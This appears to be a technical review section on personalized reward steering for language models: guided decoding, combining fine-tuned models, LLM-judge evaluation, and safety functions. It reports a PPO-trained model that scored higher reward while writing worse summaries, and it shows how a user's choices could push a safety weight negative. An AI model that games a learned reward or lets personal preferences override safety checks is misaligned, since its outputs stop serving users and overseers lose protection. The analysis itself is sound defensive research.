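Best-of-n generates n responses and discards all but one. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) instead steer the text as the model writes it. They train a second network to estimate the value V of an unfinished response, which is the average reward it would get if the original model completed it. At each step, they multiply the probability of each possible next token by e^(βV), where V is the value after adding that token and β sets the strength of the steering. They then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

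The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a person's value estimate is

V_u = Σ_k w_uk V_k

where V_k is the expected final score on basis function k. Developers can train the K estimates once, on responses from the original model, and combine them for anybody.

Suppose a response could open with "First" or "Relax". "First" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to average scores of (3, 1), while "Relax" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to (1, 2). With β = 1, the probability of "First" becomes 0.87 for Ana and 0.17 for Ben, and stays at 0.60 for Carla.

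For whole responses, this formula only approximates the best way to raise the expected reward while staying close to the original model, though Han and colleagues present it as exact. The exact solution replaces βV with the logarithm of the average of e^(βr), where r is the final reward. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0, and another leads to 4 or −4 equally often. Both have a value of 0, so the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. With β = 1, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the second opening by 27, because later steering can still avoid the bad outcome. The approximation is close when steering is gentle. It also makes personal weights easy to use, because the exact quantity for a person isn't a weighted sum of the exact quantities for the basis functions.

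Estimating a value for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so Han and colleagues do it only for the most likely ones (20 in their summarization tests) and give the others the average of those values. If the value network needs a tenth as much computation per token as the language model, generating each token takes 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3 times as much computation as using the language model alone. Best-of-128 would take 128 × 1.1 ≈ 141 times as much. In their tests, the method performed about as well as best-of-128 with at most a sixth of the computation.

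With a personal reward, a single value network with K outputs would keep compute near 3 units for any K, while six separate networks would raise it to 13. The method works without access to the language model's parameters, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider reveals.

### Combining K models

Shi and colleagues move more of the work into training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and π_0 for the original model. For each basis function, we train a copy of π_0 to score well on that function while staying close to π_0. Ideally, this gives

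π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) e^(βφ_k(x, y))

where ∝ means "proportional to". Now raise each model's probability to the power of the person's weight and multiply the results:

Π_k π_k(y|x)^(w_uk) ∝ π_0(y|x)^(Σ_k w_uk) e^(β r_u(x, y))

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is exactly the model we would get by training on person u's own reward. Nobody can compute the product for every possible response, so Shi and colleagues approximate again by applying it one token at a time and choosing the token with the highest product.

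Developers have to train K models, keep them all in memory, and run all of them for every token. With RFM's 32 functions, writing one response would take about as much computation as writing 32 with a single model. Storing each model as a small set of changes to a common one saves memory, but not computation.

Averaging the models' parameters instead takes less compute, because only one model has to run. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model isn't always among these averages. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models' outputs gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging their parameters.

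LoRe's weights always sum to one, so they fit the product formula directly. Ben's weights of (−0.5, 1) sum to 0.5, so his product would include the original model π_0 with an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1. We can correct this by multiplying by another factor of π_0 with an exponent of 1 − Σ_k w_uk, which is 0.5 for Ben. For Ana, whose weights sum to 1.5, this exponent is −0.5, so negative exponents can arise even when all the weights are positive.

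A negative exponent means dividing by a probability. Ben dislikes detail, so a token becomes more likely for him if the detail model gives it a low probability. This is correct in theory, but models estimate very small probabilities poorly. If the detail model gives a nonsense word a probability 10,000 times lower than the other models do, Ben's weight of −0.5 multiplies that word's score by 100. Shi and colleagues report that their method still works with a mix of positive and negative weights that sum to one, whereas averaging parameters does not.

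The arbitrary choice of basis matters here too. A basis that contains 5.5φ_1 − 4.5φ_2 can predict choices as well as one that contains φ_1, but training a model on that function would push it toward an extreme that perhaps no one wants. Ideal training would make the final product the same for either basis, but real training is imperfect.

Bose and colleagues show that the K language models can also be learned without a reward model. φ_k equals log(π_k/π_0)/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into LoRe's loss gives an objective that trains the K models and everyone's weights together from comparisons. Their experiments test only the reward model, not this version.

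| Method | Training after the reward model | Work for one response | Effect of a larger K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | none | write and score n responses | almost none |
| Guided decoding | a value estimate for each basis function | write one response and estimate values for some 20 tokens at each step | small with one shared value network |
| Combining models | K language models | run K models, or K + 1, at every token | proportional to K |

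### Results judged by language models

A dataset records what people chose, but those people aren't available to judge new responses, so researchers often ask a language model to judge in their place. Bose and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour common preferences and undervalue those of minorities, which is a serious weakness in a test of personalization.

Shenfeld and colleagues used guided decoding with Qwen2.5 7B for the PRISM test, in which a language model played the participants and judged the responses. PReF beat unpersonalized responses 76.7% of the time after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10, compared with 61.9% for participants' own instructions.

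Comparing PReF with steering by one shared reward is a better test of the personal weights. PReF's win rate was higher than the shared reward's by around 10% on PRISM and over 25% on Attributes. If these are percentage points, the shared reward won about 70% of the time on PRISM, and personal weights account for only about a third of the improvement over 50%. The larger gap on Attributes is unsurprising, because its simulated users have opposite traits.

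*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* tested its method, VRF, with best-of-8 on unseen PRISM users, whose weights came from real choices. GPT-5 mini wrote eight candidates per prompt in different styles, such as "conversational and natural" or "empathetic and principled". Each method picked one candidate, and GPT-5.1, given the participant's profile, compared it with the pick of a single reward model. VRF had the highest win rate in every group of users, including those with only three to five comparisons.

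This test is more independent than PReF's because the judge relied on participants' descriptions of themselves rather than on the choices that trained the model. But the candidates' styles came from labels for VRF's own basis functions, which may have given VRF an advantage. The published measure is also relative to the lowest win rate in the experiment, so readers can use it to rank the methods but can't tell how often VRF beat the single reward. A profile may also be a poor guide to a person's choices, since GPT-4o often misjudged participants' rankings in *PRISM-X* even after reading their conversations.

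### Few answers and many candidates

A response can score highest because the person would like it or because the reward model overestimates how much they would. The more candidates there are, the more the reward model tends to overestimate the highest-scoring one.

Fitting Dana's first answer with a penalty centred on zero gave her weights of (0.47, −0.24) on detail and warmth. Suppose her true weights are the same as Ana's, (1, 0.5), and that detail and warmth are independent and normally distributed among candidates, with equal variance. The table shows how much Dana would actually like the selected response, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

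| Candidates | Her true weights | Population average | Weights fitted to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.61 | 1.30 |

The fitted weights do worse than the population average, and the gap is about twice as large with 40 candidates as with 4. Although Dana likes warmth, the selected response is also colder than a typical candidate, on average by 0.46 standard deviations with 4 candidates and 0.97 with 40.

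More candidates still help her overall, but only because this example assumes that the reward is as reliable for extreme responses as for ordinary ones. Learned rewards are often least reliable on unusual text, which strong optimization tends to produce. Han and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a model to write concise summaries. The model reached a higher reward than guided decoding, but GPT-4 judged its summaries to be worse. The reward had no personal weights, so errors in such weights could not have caused this result.

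RFM showed no such decline with up to 40 candidates, but each of its users had given 30 perfectly consistent answers. Eldagla and colleagues used real choices and found that weights fitted to five answers predicted slightly less accurately than the shared weights. Best-of-n would carry this error into the responses it selects.

Guided decoding and model combination can steer responses less strongly for new users. In both methods, doubling all of a person's weights has the same effect as doubling β, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. Dana's fitted weight vector is about half as long as Ana's, so guided decoding would steer her responses about half as strongly. With best-of-n, developers could instead start from the population's weights or use fewer candidates for people who have answered few questions.

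### Fixed functions for safety and factuality

The handcrafted functions that Barreto and colleagues propose for safety and factuality protect those qualities only if the user's answers don't determine their weights.

Suppose s scores safety. A new user asks about a medicine and picks a response that scores 2 points higher on detail and 1 point lower on safety than the alternative. These differences match Dana's first comparison, with safety in place of warmth, so the fitted weights are again 0.47 for detail and −0.24 for safety. The user may only have wanted more detail, but these weights rank the less safe of two equally detailed responses higher. Someone who deliberately picks unsafe responses could make the safety weight far more negative.

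Now consider two new responses, P with scores of (4, −2) on detail and safety, and Q with (2, 1):

| Weights (detail, safety) | Reward of P | Reward of Q | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fitted: (0.47, −0.24) | 2.4 | 0.7 | P |
| Safety fixed at 1, detail fitted: (0.75, 1) | 1.0 | 2.5 | Q |
| Safety fixed at 1, strong taste for detail: (2, 1) | 6.0 | 5.0 | P |

Fixing the safety weight at 1 makes the model choose the safer response for this user, and a stronger taste for detail then accounts for their earlier choice. A fixed weight doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a strong enough personal taste can outweigh it, as the last row shows. A learned function can also counteract it. If φ_1 contains −s and a person's weight on φ_1 is 2, their overall weight on safety is 1 − 2 = −1. Fixing the safety weight during training could encourage this, because the learned functions then have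 to fit every choice people made against safety.

A minimum score is a stronger safeguard. The system would discard every response whose s falls below a limit and apply the personal weights only to the rest. Best-of-n can do this as it is, while the other two methods would need a separate check on the finished response. No personal weight can override the limit, but the safeguard still depends on s scoring unsafe responses correctly, including the unusual ones that strong optimization tends to produce.
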